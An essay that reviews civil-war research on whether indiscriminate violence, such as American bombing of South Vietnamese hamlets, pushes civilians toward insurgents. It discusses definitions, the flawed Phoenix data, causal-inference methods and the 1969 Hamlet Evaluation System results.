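# Whether indiscriminate violence drives civilians toward or away from the perpetrator

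## What indiscriminate violence is and how its effects are measured

Governments and armed groups fighting over a population have often punished whole communities for what a few of their members did. Soldiers shell the village nearest to an ambush, or burn the houses of a suspect clan, usually in the hope that the survivors will stop helping the other side. Researchers disagree about whether this works. Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, found that American bombing in 1969 moved South Vietnamese hamlets toward insurgent control. Jason Lyall's 2009 study, which Kocher et al. call "extremely careful", found that Russian shelling in Chechnya reduced insurgent attacks.

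Differences between the two wars may largely explain why the findings differ. But the researchers also measured different outcomes, control of a hamlet in one case and attacks in the other, and "indiscriminate" covers practices that civilians may experience quite differently.

### Choosing the victims

The usual definitions come from the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas. His chapter *A Theory of Irregular War I*, in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), classifies violence by the level at which the perpetrator (the armed actor who uses it) decides who is guilty. Violence is selective when the perpetrator tries to establish individual guilt, as when soldiers shoot a man because they suspect, rightly or wrongly, that he carried messages for the rebels. Violence is indiscriminate when the perpetrator targets people for a shared trait, such as their family, village or ethnic group,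 regardless of what each of them did. The German command in occupied Greece stated in writing that where it could not find the guilty, it would punish people who had no connection to the deed but whom it regarded as "co-responsible".

Whether violence is indiscriminate depends on how the victims are chosen, not on how many there are, although in everyday English the word suggests a massacre. Kalyvas cites an estimate that the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, assassinated as many as 50,000 people in a decade and a half. That violence was selective because the Viet Cong chose their victims one by one. *Killing Civilians in Civil War* (Brandsch 2020) describes a case of indiscriminate violence with far fewer deaths. In November 1941 a German company reached the Ukrainian village of Baranivka, where partisans had killed two officers and a soldier a few days before. The commander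 threatened to shoot people at random unless the villagers named the attackers. When he got no names, he picked ten men at random, and his soldiers shot them and burned most of the houses. This violence was indiscriminate because he chose the men only because they lived in Baranivka.

The definition of indiscriminate violence depends on whether the perpetrator means to find out who did what, and not on any other motive. Kocher and colleagues knew of no direct evidence that American commanders had a general plan to terrorise South Vietnamese civilians, though some units may have done so unofficially. They still class the bombing as indiscriminate, because aircraft of that period could not hit a Viet Cong supporter and spare the neutral family next door.

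Collateral damage is the hardest of these to separate out. Kalyvas (2006), in *Concepts*, the opening chapter of the same book, defines violence as deliberate harm and leaves unintended deaths out of his theory. If a strike on a fighter's house also kills his neighbours, then on a strict reading it is a selective killing with collateral damage, because the perpetrator targeted only the fighter, for what he had done. That distinction may matter little to the neighbours' relatives. If such strikes go on for months, a person's chance of dying comes to depend on who lives next door, which from the civilian's side is how indiscriminate violence works. Kocher and colleagues count bombing as indiscriminate if the perpetrator knows that civilians live in the area attacked. Their definition seems more useful for studying how civilians respond, because people respond to the danger they see. Kalyvas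 himself says that the distinction between selective and indiscriminate violence depends in practice on public perception. If a perpetrator kills isolated individuals more or less at random and passes them off as informers, the killings have the effect of selective violence for as long as people believe it.

An army may spend months gathering intelligence, conclude that one clan out of twenty supplies most of the rebels, and attack only that clan. Kocher and colleagues call this profiling. By Kalyvas's definition it is indiscriminate, however small the clan, because it discriminates between communities but not within them. Brandsch divides indiscriminate violence into "group-selective" violence, which targets a group for what it is supposed to have done, and "arbitrary" violence, which follows no discernible pattern. The distinction matters because a clan that knows why it was attacked can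 try to change its behavior, an option that victims of arbitrary violence don't have.

### What armed actors need from civilians

Most of the wars studied are irregular, meaning that insurgents avoid open battle with the incumbent (the government and its foreign allies) and hide among the population. Kalyvas calls the resulting difficulty of telling insurgents from civilians the identification problem. He cites a CIA estimate that fewer than 1% of nearly 2 million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made any contact with the insurgents. An incumbent army can usually destroy the rebels it finds, but to find them it needs information that villagers have.

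The insurgents need the same villagers for food, hiding places and recruits, and above all for their silence. They live in fear of betrayal, and with some reason. Between 1942 and 1944, the French resistance lost more people to betrayal within its own ranks than to German action. A single informer can do great damage, and the Viet Cong were satisfied with one or two secret collaborators in a government-held hamlet. So each side asks civilians, at a minimum, not to talk to the other.

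Compliance means doing what an armed actor requires, and a person can comply without supporting that actor, in the sense of having a favourable attitude towards it. Kalyvas quotes an account of the Vietnamese village of Hiep Hoa, where a farmer could attend a Viet Cong rally at midnight and vote in a government election the next morning. The local Viet Cong would then claim that 90 percent of the villagers had rallied to the revolution, while the village chief told his superiors that more than 95 percent had voted, nearly all of them for anti-Communist candidates. Neither figure is good evidence of what the farmer wanted.

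### Why they turn to indiscriminate violence

Burning villages seems a poor way for an army to get information and silence from civilians, but Kalyvas argues that armies do it mainly because selective violence is difficult. Selective violence requires names, which come from collaborators, who come forward only where the perpetrator has enough control to protect them. An incumbent therefore tends to lack information where the insurgents are strongest. Insurgents live closer to the villagers and usually know more, but they too attack indiscriminately where they have few contacts, for instance in cities that the government holds.

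A weak presence on the ground also pushes armed forces toward indiscriminate violence. In one region of the occupied Soviet Union, the Germans had under 1,700 security troops to watch over 43,000 square miles and more than 1,500 settlements. The high command told its officers to keep order by "draconian measures" rather than ask for more troops. A shortage of money is not always the problem. An American adviser in one Vietnamese province remarked that his side had fired half a million dollars' worth of howitzer shells in a month at unobserved targets, while the whole provincial budget for gathering information and intelligence was $300.

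Such measures sometimes had a logic. In March 1944 the Germans in Greece announced that after any act of sabotage they would hang three residents of the nearest village, unless somebody caught the saboteurs within 48 hours or the villagers could prove that they had actively discouraged the sabotage. The threat was meant to frighten villagers into informing.

Indiscipline also contributes to indiscriminate violence. Soldiers who have lost friends to an enemy they cannot find may take out their anger on whoever is nearby, and a Guatemalan peasant explained his own army's killings this way. Kalyvas finds this plausible for individual killings but unsatisfying for long campaigns, because it leaves out what commanders stand to gain and because anger and racism may be results of the violence as much as causes. He gives more weight to distorted career incentives. South Vietnamese officers who only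 shelled the countryside could keep their commands and even win promotion, while those who led their men out and suffered a setback risked losing their posts.

### What to count

After an army burns a village, a researcher might measure the effects by the number of insurgent attacks in the area, who now controls the village, whether more people inform, what people think of the army, or how many have left. These measures can move in opposite directions.

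Armies record attacks on their own troops, so attacks are comparatively easy to count, but they are hard to interpret. Kocher and colleagues point out that insurgents launch few attacks in places the government fully controls, because they cannot get in, and few in places they fully control themselves, because they have no need to. If the burning drives a contested village wholly over to the insurgents, attacks there may well fall. The burning would then be judged a success by the number of attacks but a failure by who controls the village. Kocher and colleagues offer this as one plausible reason why their result differs from Lyall's. Settling the matter would take evidence on who controlled the Chechen villages afterwards.

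Control means an armed actor's ability to operate in a place and keep its rival out. Under Kalyvas's test, the incumbent controls a zone if its troops and administrators can move there safely day and night, and the insurgents control it if they can keep the government out day and night. The measure's weakness is that it depends on someone's judgment. In Vietnam, American officers made these judgments, and critics have long suspected that their ratings made the American war effort look more successful than it was.

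Informing is secret, and even if an army published a count of its informers, it would not help much, because one good informer may be more useful than twenty poor ones. Attitudes are harder still to measure, because people in a war zone have strong reasons to hide what they think. Few sources reveal their private views, but one that may is the mail that the Vichy authorities opened in occupied France. Of 4,352 letters from the Montpellier region in December 1943 that mentioned what the regime called terrorism, 3,976 were hostile to the resistance and 142 were sympathetic, contrary to what observers at the time had assumed. Even this evidence is doubtful if the writers guessed that a censor would read their letters.

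When civilians flee, different measures of the violence's effect can give different results. Villagers who run from bombs no longer feed the insurgents they leave behind, and one American general in Vietnam described emptying the villages as the whole point. Yet in surveys that Kalyvas cites, refugees who had fled bombardment tended to associate it with the government side. The incumbent may thus gain control over more people while losing support. Backlash, an increase in resistance caused by the violence meant to reduce it, could appear in those refugees' attitudes but not in the number of attacks.

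### Why cause is hard to establish

Even with a perfect measure, researchers face the problem that armies do not choose their targets at random. In the Vietnamese data, American aircraft bombed hamlets under full insurgent control about ten times as often as hamlets under full government control. Because the aircraft were in large part bombing places where insurgents already were, a simple comparison would find far more insurgents in bombed hamlets than in the rest, and a reader might conclude that the bombing had created them. Researchers call this problem reverse causation.

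The error can also make indiscriminate violence look more effective than it is. Armies tend to strike after a burst of attacks, and bursts subside on their own, so a commander who shells a village after its worst week will often see fewer attacks the next week even if the shelling had no effect. Comparisons of whole wars can mislead too. Kocher and colleagues cite research finding that states turn to killing civilians when a war is going badly. If so, the killing will be correlated with defeat whether or not it contributes to it.

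Ideally, researchers would compare an attacked village with the same village in the same month without the attack. That comparison is impossible, so they use four main methods to estimate what would have happened without the attack.

**Matching** pairs each village that suffered violence with a similar one that escaped it, perhaps with the same population, terrain, wealth and side in control beforehand, and compares how the two fared. It accounts only for differences that somebody recorded. If the army bombed one of two seemingly identical villages because a patrol had seen rebels there that morning, and the patrol's report is lost, the comparison will be misleading and the researcher can't detect the problem from the data. Kocher and colleagues, who use matching, warn that it "is no panacea".

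**Difference-in-differences** compares changes instead of levels. Say that insurgents attack 10 times around a village in the month before the army shells it and 6 times in the month after, while around a village that the army leaves alone the count goes from 8 to 7. The estimated effect is

(6 − 10) − (7 − 8) = −3,

or three fewer attacks. It does not matter that the shelled village was the more violent one to begin with, because each village serves as its own baseline. The method does assume that without the shelling both counts would have changed by the same amount. That assumption fails if the army shelled the village because of an unusual spike.

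**Instrumental variables** address the problem that commanders choose where to use violence. An instrumental variable is something that changed how much violence a place suffered but had no other effect on what happened there later. For example, cloud might keep bombers away from some villages in a given month, whatever commanders intended. If the villages under clear skies suffered two more raids each, on average, and later had six more insurgent attacks, the estimate is three more attacks per raid. This works only if the clouds affected later attacks solely through the bombing. If cloud also let insurgents move about unseen, the estimate would be wrong, and researchers cannot rule that out from the data alone. Real instruments are seldom as simple as weather; Kocher and colleagues used a hamlet's earlier control ratings.

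A cutoff design, which statisticians call a regression discontinuity, requires a perpetrator who selects targets by a numerical cutoff. Suppose that a headquarters scores every village for security from 0 to 100 and shells those that score below 50. Villages that score 49 and 51 are nearly alike, but only those at 49 are shelled, so a sharp difference between the two groups afterwards is good evidence of the shelling's effect. The design fails if officers can adjust scores to move villages across the cutoff. It also estimates the effect only for villages near the cutoff, and the effect may be different in a rebel stronghold that scores 5.

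None of the four accounts well for the effects of violence beyond the place attacked. Brandsch suggests that the Germans may have been willing to make enemies in Baranivka to frighten the villages around it. If those villages became more obedient, a researcher who used them as the comparison would overestimate the backlash in Baranivka and miss what the Germans had gained. If anger spread to them instead, she would underestimate the backlash.

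## Why random danger can push civilians to the other side

Someone who would gain from a rebellion still has a reason to let others do the fighting. If rebels win land for the tenants of a province, every tenant gets land, including those who stayed at home. One more man with a rifle hardly changes the odds of winning, but he takes on the danger of fighting. The economist Mancur Olson described this free-rider problem for public benefits in general in 1965, and Gordon Tullock applied it to revolutions in 1971. If they were right, most rebellions should fail for lack of volunteers. Much later research on civil war has therefore been about how rebel leaders overcome the problem, for instance by paying recruits in loot.

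Kalyvas and Kocher (2007), in *How "Free" Is Free Riding in Civil Wars?*, argued that rebel leaders often have no free-rider problem to overcome. The free-rider argument assumes that people who stay out of a rebellion are fairly safe. That is reasonable for a riot, which most people can avoid by staying indoors, but it may be false in an irregular war, where the army cannot tell rebels from their neighbours and shells the whole village. If a man is as likely to die farming as fighting, the danger of joining gives him no reason to stay at home. If the rebels can also warn him of raids and hide him, joining may be the safer choice. Kalyvas and Kocher apply this to rank-and-file recruits. The few people who start rebellions tend to have strong convictions and accept high risks anyway.

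Mason and Krane (1989), in *The Political Economy of Death Squads*, made a similar argument about government killings. They reason that carefully targeted repression can reduce active support for the opposition, at least for a time. As the killing escalates and becomes more indiscriminate, ordinary people can no longer stay safe by avoiding politics, so they turn to the rebels for protection. Mason and Krane think governments escalate anyway because they lack the institutions, money or political will to offer reforms instead. They derive this argument from a theoretical model and use El Salvador as an illustration, which makes it plausible but doesn't establish how often it holds.

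### A worked example

Suppose that in the course of a year a perpetrator harms 10% of everyone in a district, whatever they do. The rival punishes 5% of those who comply with the perpetrator. People who join the rival get warnings and hiding places that halve their risk from the perpetrator. A villager who complies then faces a risk of 10% + 5% = 15%, while one who joins the rival faces 5%. (Simply adding the two risks ignores the small chance that both sides harm the same person.)

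Now suppose the perpetrator gets better information and harms 20% of those who resist and 1% of everyone else. Complying carries a risk of 1% + 5% = 6%, and joining the rival carries half of 20%, or 10%. Complying is now safer, even though the rival protects its members as well as before.

Some villagers will try to help neither side. If the rival leaves them alone, their risk comes only from the perpetrator:

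| What the villager does | Risk under indiscriminate violence | Risk under selective violence |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with the perpetrator | 15% | 6% |
| Helps neither side | 10% | 1% |
| Joins the rival | 5% | 10% |

When violence is selective, the free-rider problem returns because staying out is by far the safest choice. This only partly helps the perpetrator, since a villager who cares most about staying alive will not join the rebels but will not inform on them either while they can still punish informers.

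To state the condition generally, let *a* be the chance that the perpetrator harms a person who complies, and *b* the chance that it harms a person who resists without any protection. Let *r* be the chance that the rival punishes a person for complying, and *p* the share of the danger from the perpetrator that the rival's protection removes. The risk difference, a person's chance of harm if they resist minus their chance of harm if they comply, is then

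D = (1 − p) × b − (a + r).

If people considered only their safety, they should comply when D is positive and join the rival when it is negative. In the example, D is −10 percentage points under indiscriminate violence and +4 under selective violence.

Purely indiscriminate violence treats everyone alike, so *a* and *b* are the same number. If we call that number *h*, the formula shrinks to

D = −(p × h + r).

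Since *p*, *h* and *r* cannot be negative, D cannot be positive. Purely indiscriminate violence, however severe, therefore never makes complying safer for an individual than joining. If the rival protects its members at all, more violence makes joining relatively safer. If the perpetrator in the example harmed 20% of people instead of 10%, the risk would be 25% for complying and 10% for joining, and the gap would grow from 10 to 15 percentage points.

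The formula describes one person choosing alone. A whole village might lower the danger for everyone by pressing the rebels to leave, but Kocher and colleagues point out that no individual can do that.

Selective violence can also fail to deter civilians from joining the rival. If the rival's protection removed three quarters of the danger instead of half, joining would carry a risk of 5% even under the selective perpetrator, slightly less than complying. The villager must also believe that the 1% applies to him, which requires a credible promise that those who comply will be spared.

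### Are rebels really safer than their neighbours?

The example assumes that joining the rebels makes a person harder to kill. Kalyvas (2006) collects cases in which indiscriminate violence did more harm to people who had kept away from the rebels than to the rebels. A Greek villager recalled that when the Germans raided his village one evening, they caught the men with no ties to the partisans, because the men with ties slept outside the village at night. In a Greek town, a man who had seen the Germans' arrest list warned the people on it. One of them, a former communist, had cut his links with the party and saw no reason to run. The Germans executed him, while the active communists escaped.

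Cases like these can show that the pattern occurs but not how common it is. Kalyvas and Kocher tried to measure it with records from the Phoenix Program, which the United States and South Vietnam set up to find secret Viet Cong members and capture them, kill them or persuade them to defect. Their result no longer stands because the data contained an error.

The Phoenix database lists about 73,700 suspects. Analysts marked a suspect as "confirmed" if three independent sources or one irrefutable source had identified him. Kalyvas and Kocher compared 8,079 confirmed suspects with 50,889 unconfirmed ones from January 1971 onward. Government forces had killed 20% of the unconfirmed suspects and captured 32%, but had killed only 4.5% of the confirmed suspects and captured 1.3%. The other 94% of the confirmed were still at large. Kalyvas and Kocher inferred that real agents had hiding places and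 warnings to protect them, while innocent people on the list had no protection. Using a simple mathematical model, they estimated that the program had killed or captured at least 38 innocent people for every real Viet Cong agent. For killings alone, their lowest estimate was about 4.7 innocent people per agent.

Douglass (2015), in *Understanding Civil War Violence through Military Intelligence*, found that the database combines two kinds of record. Officials opened a biographical record for a suspect who was still at large, and a neutralization record for someone whom government forces had already killed or captured, or who had defected. Officials recorded confirmation only in the biographical records. The original computer stored it as a 0 or a 1, and when the files were converted to a modern format, every 0 became a "no", even where it meant only missing information. All 48,074 people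 with neutralization records therefore appeared as unconfirmed.

Nearly all the confirmed suspects were listed as at large because officials had opened their files while they were at large. Officials later updated only 6.6% of the biographical records to show that the suspect had died, defected or been caught, which is close to the 6% of confirmed suspects whom Kalyvas and Kocher counted as no longer at large. Kalyvas and Kocher had considered a related possibility, that suspects became confirmed only if they survived long enough for evidence to build up, and had found some signs against it. But they did not know about the two kinds of record. Douglass concludes that the database cannot support the comparison. The estimates of 38 and 4.7 innocents per agent depend on that comparison, so the database cannot support them either.

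In the corrected records of the Phoenix program, 45% of the people counted as neutralized were captured, 31% were killed and 24% defected. A little more than half had been unknown to the security forces beforehand, and half held low-priority support positions. Many of these people may have been innocent, or they may have been minor helpers of the Viet Cong. The records don't show which, so Phoenix is not evidence that innocent people were in more danger than rebels.

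Kalyvas and Kocher's other data come from the Argolid, a rural region of southern Greece where communist-led resistance fighters fought the Germans and their Greek militias in 1943 and 1944. They used archives to count the people each side killed over a year. About 4.8% of the region's men of military age were killed as civilians, roughly half by each side. By comparison, 20 of an estimated 500 local rebels (4%) and 14 of 300 local militiamen (4.7%) died in action. Kalyvas and Kocher conclude that it was safer to be a fighter than a civilian.

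I would not put much weight on so small a gap. The figure of 500 also appears to be the strength of the whole rebel regiment, which recruited in the neighbouring region as well. If only half of them came from the Argolid, the death rate among local rebels was 8%, well above the civilian rate. Still, civilian men in the Argolid were in serious danger, of the same order as that facing the fighters. This weakens the free-rider argument, which assumes that staying at home is safe, but it does not establish that joining was safer.

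### Revenge, unfairness and provocation

People may also join the rebels to avenge someone. In 2004, a 13-year-old rebel in Darfur, in western Sudan, told a reporter that he had joined because the other side killed his father. After the Guatemalan army killed about 50 people in the village of La Estancia, 40 young men and women left to join the guerrillas. Kalyvas cites both cases as evidence that indiscriminate violence backfires. But the young people of La Estancia also had a reason other than revenge to leave, since the army might come back for them.

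Revenge and protection lead to different expectations. Someone who wants revenge may join even when joining is the more dangerous choice, meaning D in the formula is positive. These recruits should come mostly from bereaved families, and they may keep fighting after the army changes its methods. People who want protection should join wherever the danger is high, whether or not they have lost anyone, and should lose interest when it passes. An army that stopped shelling villages might therefore win back people who joined for protection, but it would be less likely to win back those who joined for revenge.

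People seeking protection may also get it from the side that endangered them. Kalyvas and Kocher mention Chechens who joined pro-Russian militias and indigenous Guatemalans who joined government militias. Both cases make sense if joining any armed group improves a person's chances of survival, and they are hard to explain as revenge.

Unfair punishment can anger even people who have lost nobody and are in no danger themselves. In occupied Serbia the Germans decided to kill 100 Serbs for every German soldier who died, and many commanders filled the quota mainly with Jewish men already in their prisons. In one case largely Austrian troops shot Austrian Jewish refugees in reprisal for attacks by Serbian partisans. A Serbian villager could probably have learned little from this about how to stay safe. Kalyvas argues that punishment this arbitrary can make people suspect that the perpetrator means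 to destroy them all, and resistance may then seem to offer a better chance of survival.

If a sense of unfairness drives people toward the rival, their reaction should depend on how they think the perpetrator chose the victims. Ten killings that people see as punishment of known saboteurs should provoke less anger than ten that look random. News of the random killings could also turn people against the perpetrator in a distant city that no soldier threatens, where revenge and the need for protection would not.

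Rebels sometimes try to provoke reprisals. Kalyvas describes insurgents who ambushed isolated soldiers close to a village because the reprisals brought in recruits. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, points out that rebels can stage such attacks in places they do not fully control. The army then retaliates against the communities that the government had the best chance of winning over.

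Rebels can also withhold protection. When villagers evaded its taxes, the Viet Cong punished them by forcing them to stay in hamlets that the government was shelling. A tunnel open to the entire village shelters even people who do nothing for the rebels, so rebels gain recruits from the danger only if they can reserve warnings and hiding places for those who cooperate.

If rebels often decide where the army will retaliate, neighbouring villages under the same bombardment should fare differently depending on their relations with them, and reprisals should cluster around communities that had been reluctant to help the rebels. Rebels may also choose places where they were about to recruit anyway, so a study could wrongly conclude that the reprisals produced those recruits.

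Provoking an army into indiscriminate violence is a risky way to win civilian support. Armed leftists in Argentina planned a terror campaign to do this, expecting the army's violence to turn the population toward revolution. The army was as brutal as they expected, but it also destroyed the leftists, so people who hated the army had nobody to turn to.

### When the argument for joining fails

The case for joining the rebels weakens quickly if they cannot protect anyone. Kalyvas and Kocher expect that civilians will then flee, as in Darfur, or go over to the government if they can, as in Guatemala, Peru and Chechnya. Even a strong rebel movement may become less able to protect people as the violence grows. A Viet Cong official said that his movement was strongest in villages the government had not shelled and weaker where shelling was frequent, because its propagandists needed quiet. In the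 formula, *p* would fall as *h* rises. When the rebels can neither protect their members nor punish anyone for complying, D is zero, and a person who thinks only of safety has no reason to prefer either side.

Civilians must also be able to reach the rebels. Kalyvas and Kocher leave conventional wars out of their argument because civilians behind a front line usually cannot go over to the other side, however heavily it bombs them. People in cities can be nearly as cut off. In the American Civil War, people in Southern towns with Union garrisons hated the soldiers and were short of food, fuel and housing. Yet they posed less of a threat to the Union army than anyone else in the occupied South, because they had no realistic way to resist.

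Rebels may also turn volunteers away. William McNeill, an American envoy in Greece after the war, thought a shortage of weapons was the main limit on the number of guerrillas. Kalyvas and Kocher add that if membership brings protection, rebels have reason to reject people who only want to be safe. The size of a rebel army is therefore a poor guide to how many people violence has pushed toward it.

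Finally, people need at least a rough idea of the risks. The former communist who stayed at home in Greece misjudged his risk, and so did an Italian Fascist who welcomed the Germans in 1944. The soldiers asked for his papers and shot him in front of his children. People who expect their innocence to keep them safe will see no need for the rebels' protection until violence proves them wrong. An army's first indiscriminate raid may therefore find most people at home, and backlash may come only afterward. Survivors might then overestimate the danger. Kalyvas and Kocher accept that perceived risk can differ from real risk and that violence itself may distort people's judgment, but their data cover deaths, not beliefs.

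### The people who gave up

Much of the evidence for backlash comes from people who became rebels and later explained why. Lyall objects that this evidence leaves out those who considered joining and decided against it. Suppose that 60 men in a district are about to join the rebels when the army burns a village. Forty of them stay home out of fear, while 20 others, who had not meant to fight, join to avenge the burning. The rebels now have 40 recruits, and half of them will truthfully say that the army drove them to it. An interviewer who speaks only to rebels would conclude that the burning increased recruitment, although it cut recruitment by a third.

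Lyall notes that Kalyvas's review cites more than a hundred studies and 45 historical cases to support the claim that indiscriminate violence backfires. Their number does not strengthen the claim if they all rely on rebel testimony that omits the same people. According to Kocher and colleagues, Kalyvas himself admitted that his conclusion was not based on systematic research.

Counting rebels before and after an attack does not solve the problem either. Lyall gives the example of Liakhovo, a Russian village that German troops razed during the Second World War after partisans destroyed one of their convoys. The number of partisan bands in the surrounding region then rose from 39 to 74. It might have risen as much or more if the Germans had left Liakhovo alone, and there is no way to tell without a similar village that they spared to compare it with.

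The sociologist Jocelyn Viterna's work on El Salvador partly answers Lyall's objection. Her sample includes people who never fought as well as former fighters, and she found that a significant number of the women who joined the guerrillas did so mainly to survive the army's scorched-earth campaign. This is some of the best evidence that the need for protection can lead civilians to join rebels, but it does not show how many Salvadorans would have joined if the army had held back.

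## What American bombing did in South Vietnam

Evidence missing from rebel testimony has to come from records of many similar places, some attacked and others spared. Such records exist for South Vietnam because Robert McNamara, the American Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, wanted to run the war with the quantitative management he had brought to the Ford Motor Company. His department gathered field data on an unprecedented scale and fed them into mainframe computers in Saigon and Washington. Much of the data probably survive only because lawyers subpoenaed the tapes in a lawsuit involving IBM.

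In the Vietnam War, American forces dropped more than twice the tonnage of explosives dropped in the Second World War. South Vietnam, the country they were defending, received four times as much as the North, or about 500 pounds for every inhabitant of the South.

Two studies use the records to measure how the bombing affected the Viet Cong. Kocher and colleagues follow hamlets through the second half of 1969. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) covers 1970 to 1972 and relies on the way a computer rounded numbers.

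### How officers rated the hamlets

Both studies depend on the Hamlet Evaluation System, a regular questionnaire about conditions in each hamlet, a cluster of dwellings within a larger village. Kalyvas and Kocher (2009), in *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, describe it as the centrepiece of the Defense Department's quantitative analysis of the war. American district advisers, officers with the rank of major or above, filled in the forms. Each lived in his district with a small staff and relied partly on South Vietnamese officials, who visited the hamlets and interviewed residents. A typical district had 36 hamlets and was about a quarter the size of a typical American county. Kocher and colleagues compare the adviser to a county sheriff judging which of his towns are dangerous.

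When the system began in 1967, advisers graded each hamlet from A to E based on their own impressions. Two studies in 1968 found that the grades did not always match conditions, so the United States hired a consulting firm to design a more objective version. It started in July 1969 and had 169 questions about security, politics and the economy, and a computer turned the answers into ratings. Both bombing studies use this version.

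A memoir by David Donovan, who served in Vietnam, gives critics of the ratings some support. He wrote that overworked advisers passed the forms to subordinates, rushed them, and inflated the answers over time. Dell and Querubin point out that scores tended to fall during the years they study, which doesn't fit a general habit of inflation.

Both studies compare hamlets with one another, so the results would change little if every adviser rated his hamlets one step too safe. Errors linked to the bombing would bias the results more. An adviser who wanted more air strikes might exaggerate the Viet Cong presence in bombed hamlets, and one who wanted to prove that strikes worked might understate it. Kocher and colleagues think deliberate distortion is unlikely because different agencies recorded the bombing and the control ratings, and because no American analyst had an obvious motive to show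 that American bombing was failing. Dell and Querubin check the ratings against the armed forces' own records and against opinion surveys by Vietnamese interviewers. South Vietnamese officials also kept the rating system going for a year after the Americans left, and the estimated effects of bombing in that year do not differ detectably from the earlier ones.

### Why the bombs could not pick out individuals

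The F-105, a common American bomber, had a circular error probability of 447 feet, meaning that half of its bombs landed within that distance of the target. It could hit a village but not a particular house. Wind below the release point and small faults in the release mechanism and aiming computer threw bombs off course. A Navy pilot wrote in 1969 that only "sheer luck" would put a bomb on a small target.

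The weapons spread the damage further. One type of cluster bomb held 650 bomblets, each with about 300 steel pellets. In the records Kocher and colleagues use, a sortie (an attack mission) usually involved several aircraft and dropped about 14 weapons.

Pilots often had little current information about who was below. More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam were not responses to real-time intelligence, and commanders scheduled most of them in advance, under quotas. The rules of engagement required a South Vietnamese official to approve strikes on villages, but some officials gave blanket approval for their whole region.

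The rules also called for warning villagers, often by leaflet. Aircraft dropped the leaflets from high altitude, and they could drift for miles, so a villager who picked one up could not tell whether his village was a target. One leaflet showed a flattened village and warned, "if you support the Viet Cong, your village will look like this." Another told readers to save their lives by asking the Viet Cong to leave. An unarmed farmer who did so alone would have been in as much danger from the bombs as his neighbours.

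### Comparing bombed and unbombed hamlets

Kocher and colleagues counted the American sorties that struck within 2 km of each of 10,075 hamlets in September 1969. By that measure, aircraft bombed 896 hamlets, or about 9%. They measured control with one of the system's ratings, which scores the presence and activity of Viet Cong units near a hamlet from 1 (full government control) to 5 (full insurgent control). They then compared the December ratings of hamlets that had the same rating in July.

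Of the hamlets under full insurgent control in July, 74% of the bombed ones were still so in December, against 51% of the others. The counts that Kocher and colleagues publish show the same direction at every starting point:

| Rating in July 1969 | Hamlets bombed in September | Moved toward the government by December (not bombed / bombed) | Moved toward the insurgents by December (not bombed / bombed) |
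|---|---|---|---|
| Full government control | 10 | – | 31% / 60% |
| Moderate government control | 135 | 12% / 1% | 25% / 36% |
| Contested | 249 | 29% / 23% | 17% / 21% |
| Moderate insurgent control | 213 | 50% / 39% | 3% / 4% |
| Full insurgent control | 289 | 49% / 26% | – |

The difference among hamlets under full government control could easily be due to chance, because aircraft bombed only ten of them. The difference among contested hamlets, where the two sides were competing most evenly, could also easily be due to chance.

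Bombed hamlets might also have been in areas where the Viet Cong were strong and likely to gain ground anyway. Kocher and colleagues therefore ran regressions that held constant the average level of control in the surrounding district, along with the hamlet's population, wealth, terrain and distance from the border. The estimated effect of bombing hardly changed. Ten sorties in September lowered a contested hamlet's chance of being under government control in December by about 11 percentage points, and raised the chance that a hamlet under full insurgent control stayed that way by 11.5 points.

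In a matched sample of 1,273 hamlets, bombing made a contested hamlet about 10 percentage points less likely to come under government control and about 9 points more likely to come under insurgent control. These effects are moderate, averaging about a fifth of a step on the five-step scale.

Matching still cannot rule out that planners knew things the ratings missed. If the Viet Cong were stronger in a bombed hamlet than its July rating showed, and the adviser corrected the rating only by December, the bombing will seem to have caused a decline that had already happened.

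A different calculation from the same counts shows how much depends on the method. Between July and December the average rating of the bombed hamlets fell from 3.71 to 3.56, a move toward the government. The average for the other hamlets fell from 2.78 to 2.68. A simple difference-in-differences is then

(3.56 − 3.71) − (2.68 − 2.78) = −0.05,

which slightly favours the bombing. This calculation has its own bias. A third of the bombed hamlets started at 5, the top of the scale, where a rating can only stay put or fall, so they were likely to improve even if bombing did nothing. Comparing hamlets with the same starting rating, as Kocher and colleagues do, avoids that problem but is open to the one about hidden Viet Cong strength. The biases run in opposite directions, and the comparison of changes ends up close to zero. On the 1969 data alone, the case that bombing helped the Viet Cong is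 therefore reasonable but not secure.

### Past control as an instrument

Kocher and colleagues tried to settle the matter with instrumental variables, using hamlets' control ratings in July and August as the instrument for bombing in September. The ratings do predict the bombing, since aircraft went where the insurgents were. Kocher and colleagues argue that once they hold the September rating constant, the July and August ratings are related to control in December only through the bombing.

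That assumption is hard to accept if the ratings contain errors. Two hamlets might both be rated 3 in September, although one was rated 4 in July and the other 2. The Viet Cong are probably still stronger in the first, because a single month's rating is a rough measure and insurgent networks last. The first hamlet will therefore tend to have a worse rating than the second in December, whether or not anyone bombs it.

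The size of the results suggests that something like this happened. In one of the models, a July rating one step worse predicts about a sixth of an extra sortie in September, and the estimated effect of a sortie is about one and a half steps. Multiplying the two implies that a hamlet one step worse in July was about a quarter of a step worse in December. Persistence alone could plausibly explain a difference of that size. But the instrumental-variable method attributes all of it to the sixth of a sortie, which makes one sortie appear to worsen a hamlet's rating by one and a half steps.

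When the researchers replaced the number of sorties with a yes-or-no measure of bombing, the estimate was 9.24 steps, although a hamlet can move at most four steps on a scale from 1 to 5. The matching estimate for the same measure is about 0.2 steps.

Even if one discounts the estimate's size because a linear model fits a five-step scale badly, its direction is not good evidence. Persistent insurgent strength would make the estimate positive even if the bombing had no effect. Kocher and colleagues also report a statistical test that found no sign of a bad instrument. The test checks whether the July and August ratings give similar estimates when each is used as the instrument. Two ratings of the same hamlet a month apart probably share the same flaw, in which case the estimates would agree and both be wrong.

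Dell and Querubin raise the same objection to the instrument, that past insurgent activity is probably related to the other causes of later insurgent activity. In *Broken Instruments*, Gallen and Raymond (2021) draw on a dataset of roughly 960 instrumental-variable papers to warn about economics in general that a variable's past values are likely to fail as instruments when the variable affects outcomes that persist even mildly.

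Inflated estimates are common in political science too. *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?* (2023) re-analyses 70 instrumental-variable designs from three leading journals. In most of them, the instrumental estimate was much larger than the ordinary regression estimate. In the non-experimental studies, the gap was widest where the instrument was weakest, a pattern that invalid instruments would produce.

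The instrumental-variable results add little to the 1969 evidence. What remains is the direct comparison, the regressions and the matching.

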